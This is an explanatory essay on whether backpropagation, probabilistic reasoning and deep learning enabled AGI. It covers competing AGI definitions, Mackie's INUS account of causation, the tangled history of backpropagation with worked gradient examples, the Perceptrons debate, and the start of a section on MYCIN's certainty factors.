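# Backpropagation, probabilistic reasoning and deep learning as advances that may have enabled AGI

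## What it means for an advance to enable general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about where that line falls, and some prominent figures in the industry think current systems have already crossed it. Today's systems build on decades of research, and accounts of that research often single out three strands: backpropagation, a way of working out how to adjust a neural network; probabilistic reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities; and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Saying that one of these "enabled" AGI can mean several different things, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different claims.

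### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the answer on. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different jobs.

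Training sets a network's weights automatically, using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A toy network might have a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is off by 4, and if the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. Raising *w* by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.016, so the slope of the loss is −16 and *w* should go up. Training moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss, by some fraction of the slope. If that fraction is a tenth, *w* goes from 1 to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. A few more steps bring *w* close to 3.

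A network with a billion weights has a billion such slopes, and the gradient is the list of them. For each of a great many examples, training runs the network, measures the loss, finds the gradient and moves every weight a little. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

People cite backpropagation because it computes the whole gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, in a single backward pass through the network. Nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the change would take a billion runs for one small step in a network with a billion weights. People cite probabilistic reasoning because it gave AI a consistent way to represent uncertainty and revise it as evidence comes in. They cite deep learning because many-layered networks learn from the data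 which features matter, whereas engineers used to design those features themselves.

### What counts as AGI

Whether an advance was needed for AGI can't be determined without a definition of AGI. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the term was once confined to technical papers and its meaning has shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang stated that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. If Huang and Brockman are nevertheless right, the advances already made are enough for AGI, and the only remaining question is which of them enabled it.

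The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Under his proposed test, a system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg co-wrote, sets a similar bar, roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and places it on a continuum of intelligence with no sharp boundary.

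Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If the step from minimal to full AGI required a new discovery, two people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether that discovery was necessary for AGI, because one meant minimal AGI and the other meant full AGI.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, accepts only the demanding version. In an interview with Big Technology, he said that AGI must have every cognitive ability found in people, "and I mean all". He requires the system to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than proving one. This distinction now applies to real systems. Genewein and colleagues list two proofs among the things frontier AI can already do at high cost: one about the equations of fluid flow (finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum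 computing. Both answer questions that people had posed. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's own test, which is to train a system only on what was known by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A third kind of definition borrows from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep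 learning and retain new things.

Those scores are old by the standards of the field, but the definition still sets AGI at 100%, so a model that is perfect at everything except lasting memory stops at 90%. Whatever supplies that memory, whether a new discovery or ordinary engineering, is necessary under this definition. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis has complained about the same gap, saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so no advance in making robots move could be necessary for AGI in their sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that this family of definitions does not settle whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform well when prompted. If performing well when prompted is enough, methods for making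 models act autonomously are not necessary either.

### Necessary, sufficient, part of a recipe, or merely faster

The most useful vocabulary here comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) opens with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. They mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a combination of conditions that was enough to start the fire. The short-circuit was not enough by itself, since there would have been no fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot. Other combinations would also have been enough, such as one involving an overturned oil stove. Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

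The same fire illustrates three other claims that people confuse with this one. Oxygen was necessary, because a house cannot burn without it. The whole combination was sufficient. If a draught from an open window made the curtains catch ten minutes earlier, it only hastened the fire, because the house would have burned without it.

| Claim | In the house fire | Made about backpropagation | What would refute it |
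|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Oxygen | Every route to AGI uses it | One workable route without it |
| Sufficient | Short-circuit, curtains, oxygen and no sprinkler, all together | It would produce AGI with nothing else added | Having it and still lacking AGI |
| INUS condition | Short-circuit | Some workable recipe for AGI fails if one removes it | Showing that it is redundant in every such recipe |
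| Accelerating | Draught | AGI would have come without it, but later | Showing that AGI would have come just as soon, or never |

Hardly anyone thinks a single technique is sufficient for AGI, but some people think a collection of techniques is. For example, some believe that existing methods plus more computing power will lead to AGI.

Mackie's formal version is short. Say that a condition is minimally sufficient if it is enough for the result and contains nothing redundant. Let *A* be the short-circuit and *X* the rest of its combination, and let *Y* stand for all the other minimally sufficient combinations. The fire, *P*, then happens exactly when this holds:

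(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

*A* is an INUS condition of *P* if neither *A* alone nor *X* alone is enough for *P*. Mackie adds that *A* may also appear in every alternative combination that makes up *Y*, in which case *A* is necessary too. Often the evidence shows that something is "at least" an INUS condition but leaves open whether it is more than that. AI has only one history, which shows the combination people actually used but very little about the alternatives in *Y*. Even overwhelming evidence that backpropagation is a working part of today's systems could therefore fail to show whether it is necessary.

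A factor can also be necessary in a particular set of conditions and still be replaceable. The curtains would not have burned without the short-circuit, but an overheated iron in its place would also have set them alight. Mackie explicitly allows that some other factor *K* may combine with the same conditions *X* to give the same result. In AI research, *K* would be a substitute for a technique. Finding one would refute the claim that the original technique was necessary, but that technique would still be a cause of what happened.

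Mackie describes a kind of necessity between "needed in one recipe" and "needed in all possible recipes". He calls a factor "necessary *post factum*" if it was part of every sufficient combination that was actually present. In his example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so the defeat depended on it, even though a team can lose in many other ways. A technique could have the same standing in AI if every research programme with a real prospect of success relied on it, while some route that nobody pursued did not.

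Mackie's formula contains no dates, so the draught drops out as redundant. If the result includes a date, the draught can belong in the formula again. When the question is why the house was alight *by midnight*, a difference of ten minutes may determine whether it was. Similarly, "AGI by 2030" and "AGI eventually" are different results, and an advance can be necessary for the first while only hastening the second.

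One can estimate how many years an accelerating advance saves. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and that spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together, these increase the available computing power nearly fourfold each year. At that pace, a method that cuts the computation needed for some result by a factor of ten saves a little under two years. This estimate applies only if the old method would have reached the same result with more computation. If no amount of computation would have been enough, the new method did more than save time.

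### Lists of landmarks, and how finely to cut them

Most people who talk about enabling advances work from some list, usually an informal one. The writer Scott Alexander gave a typical example in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. His landmarks on the road to modern language models are "something like" these:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with further layers between input and output
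- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, and with it chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, at the price of more computation per answer

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks, if AGI needs a new paradigm, how far back that paradigm and the language model share a common ancestor. On his account, the paradigms expected by two well-known sceptics of language models would branch off at different points. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still fall within deep learning, though they will not be language models, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of insights from deep learning with something else. In Mackie's terms, both allow that deep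 learning could belong to a set of conditions sufficient for AGI, but deny that the existing set is complete.

Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. This is a decent argument that networks of some kind belong to at least one sufficient set, the one evolution found, but it does not show that every sufficient set contains them. Alexander says only that AGI will "very likely" use neural networks and "probably" use deep learning, which he grants is not exactly analogous to the brain.

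The list omits backpropagation, probabilistic methods, data and hardware. Without backpropagation, nothing in it between 1967 and 2010 explains how anyone trained networks with many layers. Hardware is an especially large omission, because Genewein and colleagues trace a 1.5-fold annual improvement in computing per dollar back six decades, which compounds to a factor of more than thirty billion.

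None of this makes the list wrong, partly because what counts as a cause depends on the background assumed in asking for one, which Mackie called the causal field. The virus is the answer to what causes influenza in people generally, but it is part of the background when the question is why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill. Alexander is listing ideas, and takes for granted that computers kept getting cheaper and the amount of text kept growing. An explanation of why AI took off in the 2010s and not the 1970s would have to include the hardware.

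The remaining differences are about how finely to divide the advances. "Modern deep learning" is a broad category that includes backpropagation. Probabilistic reasoning is harder to place, since it is less a single step between the perceptron and the chatbot than a body of mathematics that several steps draw on. The Median Group, a research organisation, uses a much finer division and has tried to count the individual insights. A finer division has some merit. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, and a list of six landmarks will miss most of those changes.

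Mackie remarks in a footnote that a combination can be minimally sufficient at one level of analysis but not at another. The choice of level can determine whether something counts as necessary. It is hard to see how anyone could train a large network without some computationally practical way of telling which weights to change, and in which direction. Showing that training requires such a method does not show that it requires backpropagation, which is one particular method and so is far more likely to have a substitute.

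## Backpropagation, 1960s to 1989

The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which weights to change, and in which direction. An error appears at the output, but any of the weights behind it may have contributed. The last layer is easy to correct because the trainer knows what each output unit should have produced, but nobody knows the right value for a hidden unit, one between the input and the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, pointed out that a learning procedure must therefore determine when the hidden units should be active, which amounts to determining what they should represent. Their short paper in *Nature* made backpropagation famous, although they were far from the first to discover it.

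### Working out the gradient backwards

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus. If *b* changes twice as fast as *a*, and *c* changes six times as fast as *b*, then *c* changes twelve times as fast as *a*. A network is a long chain like this, with the weights at one end and the loss at the other.

Take the smallest network that has a hidden unit. Its input is *x* = 2, which a first weight, *w₁* = 0.5, multiplies. The hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A second weight, *w₂* = 3, multiplies the result to give the output *y*. The right answer, or target, is *t* = 1, and the loss is *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)². A forward pass computes everything in order:

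- sum going into the hidden unit: *z* = *w₁x* = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- output of the hidden unit: *h* = ReLU(1) = 1
- output of the network: *y* = *w₂h* = 3 × 1 = 3
- loss: *L* = ½(3 − 1)² = 2

The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input. The symbol ∂*L*/∂*y* stands for the slope of *L* as *y* changes. Each line takes a slope that an earlier line has already found and multiplies it by one new number:

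- ∂*L*/∂*y* = *y* − *t* = 2
- ∂*L*/∂*w₂* = ∂*L*/∂*y* × *h* = 2 × 1 = 2
- ∂*L*/∂*h* = ∂*L*/∂*y* × *w₂* = 2 × 3 = 6
- ∂*L*/∂*z* = ∂*L*/∂*h* × 1 = 6, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive sums
- ∂*L*/∂*w₁* = ∂*L*/∂*z* × *x* = 6 × 2 = 12

The gradient is therefore 12 for *w₁* and 2 for *w₂*. As a check, raising *w₁* by 0.001 increases the loss from 2 to about 2.012, and raising *w₂* by the same amount increases it to about 2.002. The weight further from the error has a gradient six times as large because the input doubles any change in it and the second weight then triples the result.

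Both slopes are positive, so both weights should go down. If each moves by 0.01 times its slope, *w₁* falls to 0.38 and *w₂* to 2.98. The output drops from 3 to about 2.26 and the loss from 2 to about 0.80. If the slopes had stayed constant, the loss would have fallen further, to 0.52. But the slopes change as the weights move, which is why training takes many small steps.

Real networks have many units in each layer, and each unit usually feeds several units in the next. Its output then affects the loss by several routes, and the effects add up. Write *hᵢ* for the output of unit *i*, *zⱼ* for the sum going into unit *j* of the next layer, and *wⱼᵢ* for the weight between them. Then:

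∂*L*/∂*hᵢ* = Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ* × ∂*L*/∂*zⱼ*

∂*L*/∂*wⱼᵢ* = *hᵢ* × ∂*L*/∂*zⱼ*

The top formula carries the slopes back one layer, and the bottom one converts them into slopes for the weights. Multiplying ∂*L*/∂*hᵢ* by the slope of the unit's rule gives ∂*L*/∂*zᵢ*, and the process repeats one layer further back.

One could get the same answer by tracing every route from a weight to the loss, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding up the products. But as Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the work typically grows exponentially with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, there are 100¹⁰ routes, or a hundred billion billion, from a single input to a single output. These routes share only about 90,000 connections, and the backward pass processes each connection once.

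### What a gradient costs

For a network with *n* weights, finding the gradient by nudging each weight in turn takes *n* + 1 runs. In 1982 the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe called it "a common misconception" that gradients had to take this much computation. In a passage that Griewank quotes, Wolfe wrote that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone. Griewank states more formally that the gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the work of the original calculation, however many variables there are. The multiple is 3 if one counts only multiplications, in calculations made up of polynomial operations.

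This efficiency depends on the loss being a single number. Finding how each of many separate outputs depends on each weight generally takes more computation as the number of outputs grows, and Griewank shows that no method can avoid this. The backward pass also needs values from the forward pass (the example above reused *x* and *h*), so the computer has to store or recompute them. Every step of the calculation must also have a usable slope.

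Backpropagation also works outside neural networks. In *Backpropagation Through Time*, Werbos described its core as a way to calculate derivatives exactly and efficiently in any large system built from known, differentiable functions. Weather forecasters were among the first to use it, to fit the current state of a simulated atmosphere to observations.

Backpropagation only computes the gradient. Changing the weights is the job of a separate method, usually gradient descent, which moves each weight against its slope:

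Δ*w* = −ε × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ε is the step size, 0.01 in the example. Rumelhart and colleagues improved on this by adding a fraction of the previous change to each new one, so that a weight changes faster when successive gradients agree. People often use "backpropagation" loosely for the whole training procedure. This matters in arguments about who invented what and about whether backpropagation is necessary, because gradient descent could be replaced by a method that still needs backpropagation, and the gradients for descent could be computed another way.

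### A method with many discoverers

Engineers faced the credit assignment problem before neural network researchers solved it. In optimal control, engineers choose a series of actions, such as how to steer an aircraft at each moment, to get the best final result. An early action affects the result only through everything that comes after it, just as an early weight affects the loss only through the later layers. By 1960 control theorists were dealing with this by passing slopes backwards through time. Many others arrived at some version of the method over the next 25 years.

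| When | Who | Field | What they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson, Stuart Dreyfus | Optimal control | Slopes passed back one stage at a time |
| About 1965 | Gerardi Ostrowski | Chemical engineering | The backward method, for process models |
| 1967 | Shun-ichi Amari | Pattern classification | Gradient descent in a network of several layers, by a less efficient route |
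| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | The general, efficient method, with no mention of neural networks |
| 1971 to 1982 | Paul Werbos | Forecasting and models of the mind | The general method, and its use on neural networks |
| 1982 to 1986 | David Rumelhart; separately David Parker and Yann LeCun | Neural networks | The method, and in Rumelhart's case the experiments that made it popular |

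Even this list is incomplete. Griewank adds people who came to the method through electronic circuits, compilers and the theory of algebraic computation, and includes himself. In the summer of 1987, several months after the *Nature* paper appeared, a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient needed substantially more computation than the function itself. He reinvented the technique while trying to find one.

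Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, wanted to know how rounding errors build up. A computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, and he needed to work out how much each rounding error contributed to the error in the final answer. This is credit assignment again, with arithmetic operations in place of weights. Griewank relates that Linnainmaa thought of the method in 1970, in a park in Copenhagen. Accounts that date the discovery to 1970 refer to his master's thesis, which he wrote in Finnish, while those that date it to 1976 refer to the English-language article in which he published some of its results. He did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people noticed it until Griewank phoned him in the late 1980s.

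Werbos did see what the method could do for neural networks, but he struggled to persuade others. By his own later account, he worked it out around 1971 as a graduate student at Harvard, while trying to express Freud's notion of a flow of psychic energy in mathematics. He wanted to write it up for a computing course, but his professors doubted that it would work and told him to prove some theorems first. He sought support from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who replied that everybody knew neurons produced only ones and zeros. When Werbos simplified the idea, his committee agreed that it would work but rejected it as too simple for a Harvard doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch finally sponsored a thesis that used the method to forecast nationalism, and Werbos received his degree in 1974. A 1978 journal article promoted the technique but omitted the appendix explaining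 it because of page limits.

This story rests largely on Werbos's memory, two decades later, of people who had turned him down. The dates are more certain. Werbos (1988) wrote in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* that he developed his general formulation in 1974, the year of his thesis. He published his proposal to train neural networks with it in 1982, around the time Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, discovered the method independently.

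### Who deserves the credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of a Swiss AI laboratory, is the most persistent critic of the usual account of backpropagation's origins. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he argues that in 1970 Linnainmaa published what people now call backpropagation, that in 1982 Werbos proposed it for neural networks, and that Rumelhart's group then analyzed a known method experimentally. He complains that several researchers who republished the method in the 1980s did not cite this earlier work, even in later surveys. He treats the control theorists' methods as precursors because they passed slopes only from each stage to the one before, did not allow for connections that skip stages, and did not save computation when most possible connections were missing.

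The dispute flared up after Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize and Schmidhuber objected to the reasons given for it. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied on Reddit, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

Schmidhuber is an interested party, and much of his history celebrates his own group, but he is right about the citations missing from the *Nature* paper. Rumelhart and colleagues list four references and credit Parker and LeCun with finding variants independently, but don't mention Linnainmaa, Werbos, Amari or anyone in control theory. Rumelhart later said they had not known about the earlier discoveries, which is believable because most of them were obscure.

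Schmidhuber therefore has a good case on priority, but influence matters more when asking which events led to today's systems. The *Nature* paper did a great deal to revive neural networks in the 1980s, while a Finnish thesis that hardly anyone read probably did little. Yet even the *Nature* paper looks replaceable, because Werbos, Parker and LeCun would still have had versions of the method by 1985 if Rumelhart had spent 1982 on something else. His discovery may have brought the revival forward by a few years, like the draught in Mackie's house fire. The number of people who found the method doesn't settle whether AI could have done without it.

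### The experiments of 1986

The *Nature* paper's main claim was that hidden units trained with backpropagation come to represent useful features that nobody designed. Rumelhart and colleagues supported it with two small experiments.

In one experiment, a network received a row of six inputs, each either on or off, and had to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about the middle. Connecting the inputs directly to the output cannot work, because a single input by itself carries no information about symmetry. The network had two hidden units and started from small random weights. The randomness mattered because hidden units that started out identical would have received identical corrections and stayed identical. The network learned the task after 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns.

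In each of the network's two hidden units, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left the unit off. The weights came in three sizes, in the ratio 1:2:4, so only a symmetrical pattern could cancel. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first with the signs reversed. Any asymmetrical pattern therefore turned on one of the two units, and that unit switched off the output.

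The other experiment used two family trees with the same structure, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italian people. A network with three hidden layers received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to turn on the units for the right answers, in this case Colin's two aunts. The researchers trained it for 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got the remaining four right.

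Each person had a separate input unit, so the input showed nothing about anyone's age or nationality. Yet of the six hidden units that encoded people, one came to represent whether a person was English or Italian, another the person's generation, and another their branch of the family. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so the network represented an English person and the matching Italian almost identically, and what it learned about one family could help with the other.

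These experiments are weak tests of generalisation. The symmetry network saw every possible pattern during training, and four held-out facts are very few. They give much better evidence that the hidden units had learned meaningful features, because anyone could read those features off the weights.

### NETtalk and LeNet

Within three years, researchers had applied backpropagation to practical tasks. NETtalk, which the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski presented in 1987, learned to convert written English into pronunciation. Sejnowski first tried both backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine, a network he and Hinton had developed whose units switch randomly. Backpropagation was about ten times faster and, with longer training, more accurate.

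NETtalk had 18,629 weights. Estimating each gradient by nudging the weights one by one would have taken 18,630 runs of the network, so training it that way was already impractical. By the statistical standards of the time, it also had far too many weights, and people warned Sejnowski that it would overfit, memorising its training examples and then failing on new ones. But it generalised well, and became famous enough to appear on the *Today* show on American television.

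LeNet, a convolutional network that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1989, read handwritten zip codes. In a convolutional network, a unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and copies of that unit with the same weights take input from every other patch. If the network learns to detect a pen stroke in one place, it can then detect it anywhere, and it has far fewer separate weights to learn.

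Shared weights cause little trouble for backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues had already dealt with them in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in at each time step. They treated each time step as another layer with the same weights, then averaged the slopes for all the copies of a weight and changed every copy by the same amount.

The ideas behind LeNet also predated it. Schmidhuber traces the layout of convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979, and credits Alex Waibel with combining convolution, shared weights and backpropagation for speech in 1987. LeNet applied much the same combination to images. Backpropagation set the weights, but LeNet's success also depended on a structure that people had chosen to suit images.

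### Objections about hills and neurons

Many researchers in the 1980s had reasons to expect little from backpropagation. A common worry was local minima. Gradient descent always moves downhill, so it can get stuck at a point that is lower than everything nearby but well above the lowest point overall. Hinton raised this objection when Rumelhart described backpropagation to him in 1982, and for a time he preferred to work on Boltzmann machines.

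By 1986 both men could reply from experience. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that gradient descent could not guarantee the best solution, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in a poor one. This had happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections added dimensions to the space of possible weights, which provided paths around the barriers that had trapped the smaller networks. A network is stuck only when no small change to its weights would reduce its error, and adding weights increases the number of possible changes.

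This explanation has held up well. There is still no general guarantee that training finds the lowest possible loss, but in practice large networks seldom need one, because many different settings of their weights work well enough. The objection rested on the assumption that a solution short of the best would usually be bad.

Another objection came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a device that either fires or doesn't, and most early networks copied this. Such units make backpropagation useless. Suppose the ReLU in the worked example were a switch that outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 1, so the unit still outputs 1 and the loss is still 2. Lowering *w₁* from 0.5 to 0.499 now changes nothing, because the switch stays on. The slope for *w₁* is therefore zero, even though *w₁* needs to change.

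Early networks used units that switched abruptly between on and off, which probably held the field back by years. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built the best-known early learning networks, wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but his units were switches and he had to rely on rules of thumb. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single units by gradient descent at about the same time. They kept the hard switch when they moved on to two layers, and never found a way to train both layers.

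The remedy was to use units whose output changes gradually. In 1986 the usual choice was an S-shaped curve, which behaves like a softened switch. Its slope never exceeds a quarter, and multiplying many such slopes together can leave the early layers of a deep network with almost no gradient, a problem that held up work on deeper networks. Werbos argued that gradual units were also biologically reasonable, because real neurons fire in volleys whose strength varies continuously. The point about neurons was in any case not a good objection to building machines, because a program that recognises zip codes doesn't have to work like a brain. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains, though whether brains do something equivalent remains a separate question.

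### *Perceptrons* and the problem of scale

The most serious criticism came from Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with him at MIT. They published *Perceptrons* in 1969 and reissued it in 1988 with a long new epilogue. The book's perceptrons were networks like Rosenblatt's. They have a layer of fixed detectors, each of which checks an image for a simple feature, and an output unit that compares a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs with a threshold. Only the weights can change.

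The simplest failure is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an output unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights *a* and *b*, and turns on when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ. It must turn on when either input is on alone, so *a* > θ and *b* > θ. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ ≥ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ is not negative. The unit therefore also turns on when both inputs are on, so no choice of weights lets it compute XOR.

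In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert applied the same kind of reasoning to a more interesting problem, telling whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. They drew a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected if either its left or its right end is changed, but is disconnected if both are changed. If each detector covers only a small area, none covers both ends. To classify the figure correctly after either change alone, the machine needs each change to add enough votes to turn a no into a yes. Making both changes then raises the total further, so the machine wrongly classifies the disconnected figure as connected.

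Other theorems in the book concern the resources a perceptron needs. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, works through parity, the task of determining whether the number of points in a picture is odd. At least one detector must take input from all the points. The machine also needs very large weights. In the standard form that Liu analyses, a picture of just 20 points requires a weight more than 500,000 times the gap between the machine's totals for "odd" and "even".

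These theorems are correct, but they are about machines whose detectors are not trained. A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR. If *s* is the sum of the two inputs, then ReLU(*s*) − 2 × ReLU(*s* − 1) gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2. Researchers in the 1960s lacked a good way to learn the hidden weights, which backpropagation later provided. The hidden units in the symmetry experiment also received all six inputs, so theorems about detectors that receive only some of the inputs did not apply to them.

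The book has a reputation for killing research on neural networks for more than a decade. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance at the money going into neural networks, but protested that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons *can* do. He thought the field had wanted a verdict on whole classes of machine and had read one into the book. Schmidhuber objects that the book dealt with an obsolete problem, because Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine were already training networks with several hidden layers, one layer at a time, in 1965. He adds that such research continued through the 1970s, especially outside the English-speaking world. Widrow and Hoff gave up on multi-layer networks because they couldn't get them to learn, a difficulty that would have discouraged researchers even without the book.

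Minsky and Papert also predicted, on grounds that did not depend on the theorems, that learning machines would scale poorly. In 1969 they reported that the machines built so far did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems got harder, and that making the machines bigger seldom helped much. In 1988 they made the same criticism of networks trained with backpropagation. Papert summarised it by saying that the new work might be "built on quicksand", because it consisted of toy problems with no theory to show that the methods would work at a realistic size. He thought that networks "scale very badly".

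Papert's favourite example was a network that needed 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle to learn XOR, which has only four possible inputs. He noted that either half of the task, recognising "on, off" or recognising "off, on", is much easier to learn alone. *Perceptrons* had shown that in some cases two things could be harder to learn in the same network than separately, by an arbitrarily large factor. This was a reason to worry about large networks if they had to learn thousands of things at once.

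Papert also rejected the idea that better computers had brought neural networks back. He wrote that the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was surely right about the smallest ones. The symmetry experiment presented patterns to a tiny network 91,200 times, which required very roughly ten million arithmetic operations, and a large computer of 1970 could have done these in minutes. Minsky later said nearly the opposite, that the computers of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for backpropagation. Both could be true, since a computer that could run a toy problem may still have been too slow or expensive for useful ones.

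The prediction about scale turned out to be badly wrong, though doubts were reasonable in 1988, when the best counterexample, NETtalk, was one network doing one job. Networks with billions of weights, trained with backpropagation, now hold conversations and prove open conjectures, and each learns thousands of skills in the same set of weights. Learning one skill often helps with another, as it did in a small way with the English and Italian families.

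Part of the reason is that backpropagation computes a gradient with only a small multiple of the work of a forward pass, whatever the network's size. A network with a thousand times as many weights therefore needs roughly a thousand times as much work per example. Nudging each weight separately would take about a million times as much, since there would be a thousand times as many runs and each would take a thousand times as long. Computers became cheap enough to make the thousandfold increase affordable.

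That establishes how much computation each step takes, but not how many steps a hard problem needs, which was closer to what worried Minsky and Papert. In the epilogue they complained that enthusiasts had mistaken a particular way of computing a gradient for a new kind of learning, free of the old limits of hill-climbing. They were right about that but underestimated how far hill-climbing would go, and nobody in 1988 had a theory that could have predicted it. Finding out took much larger experiments, which became possible only with more data and faster hardware.

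## Probabilistic reasoning, 1980s to the present

Only a minority of AI researchers worked on neural networks in the 1980s. Most wrote programs that reasoned by rules and logic, where a statement is either true or false. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability.

Logical rules are convenient because they are modular. If a program has the rule "parallel lines never meet" and the fact that two lines are parallel, it can conclude that they never meet, regardless of how it got the fact or what else it has stored. Programmers can therefore add rules one at a time. In medicine, however, a symptom only makes a disease more likely. MYCIN, a program from the mid-1970s for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, kept the modular rules but attached a "certainty factor" to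 each, a number between −1 and 1 representing how much the evidence should change one's belief in the conclusion.

### Why certainty factors broke down

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman explains the method with a story in which Mr Holmes's neighbour, Dr Watson, phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule "if Watson calls, then alarm" gets a certainty factor of 0.5. The same rule for Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, gets 0.9, and "if alarm, then burglary" gets 0.99. If both neighbours call, their factors combine to 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. Factors along a chain multiply, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

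The method goes wrong when Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and then hears about one on the radio. The news makes it more likely that the alarm sounded, so the rule from alarm to burglary raises his belief in a burglary. The news should lower that belief, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. If Holmes adds a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries, the news lowers his belief in a burglary even if nobody has called, when it should have no effect. To get every case right, he would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

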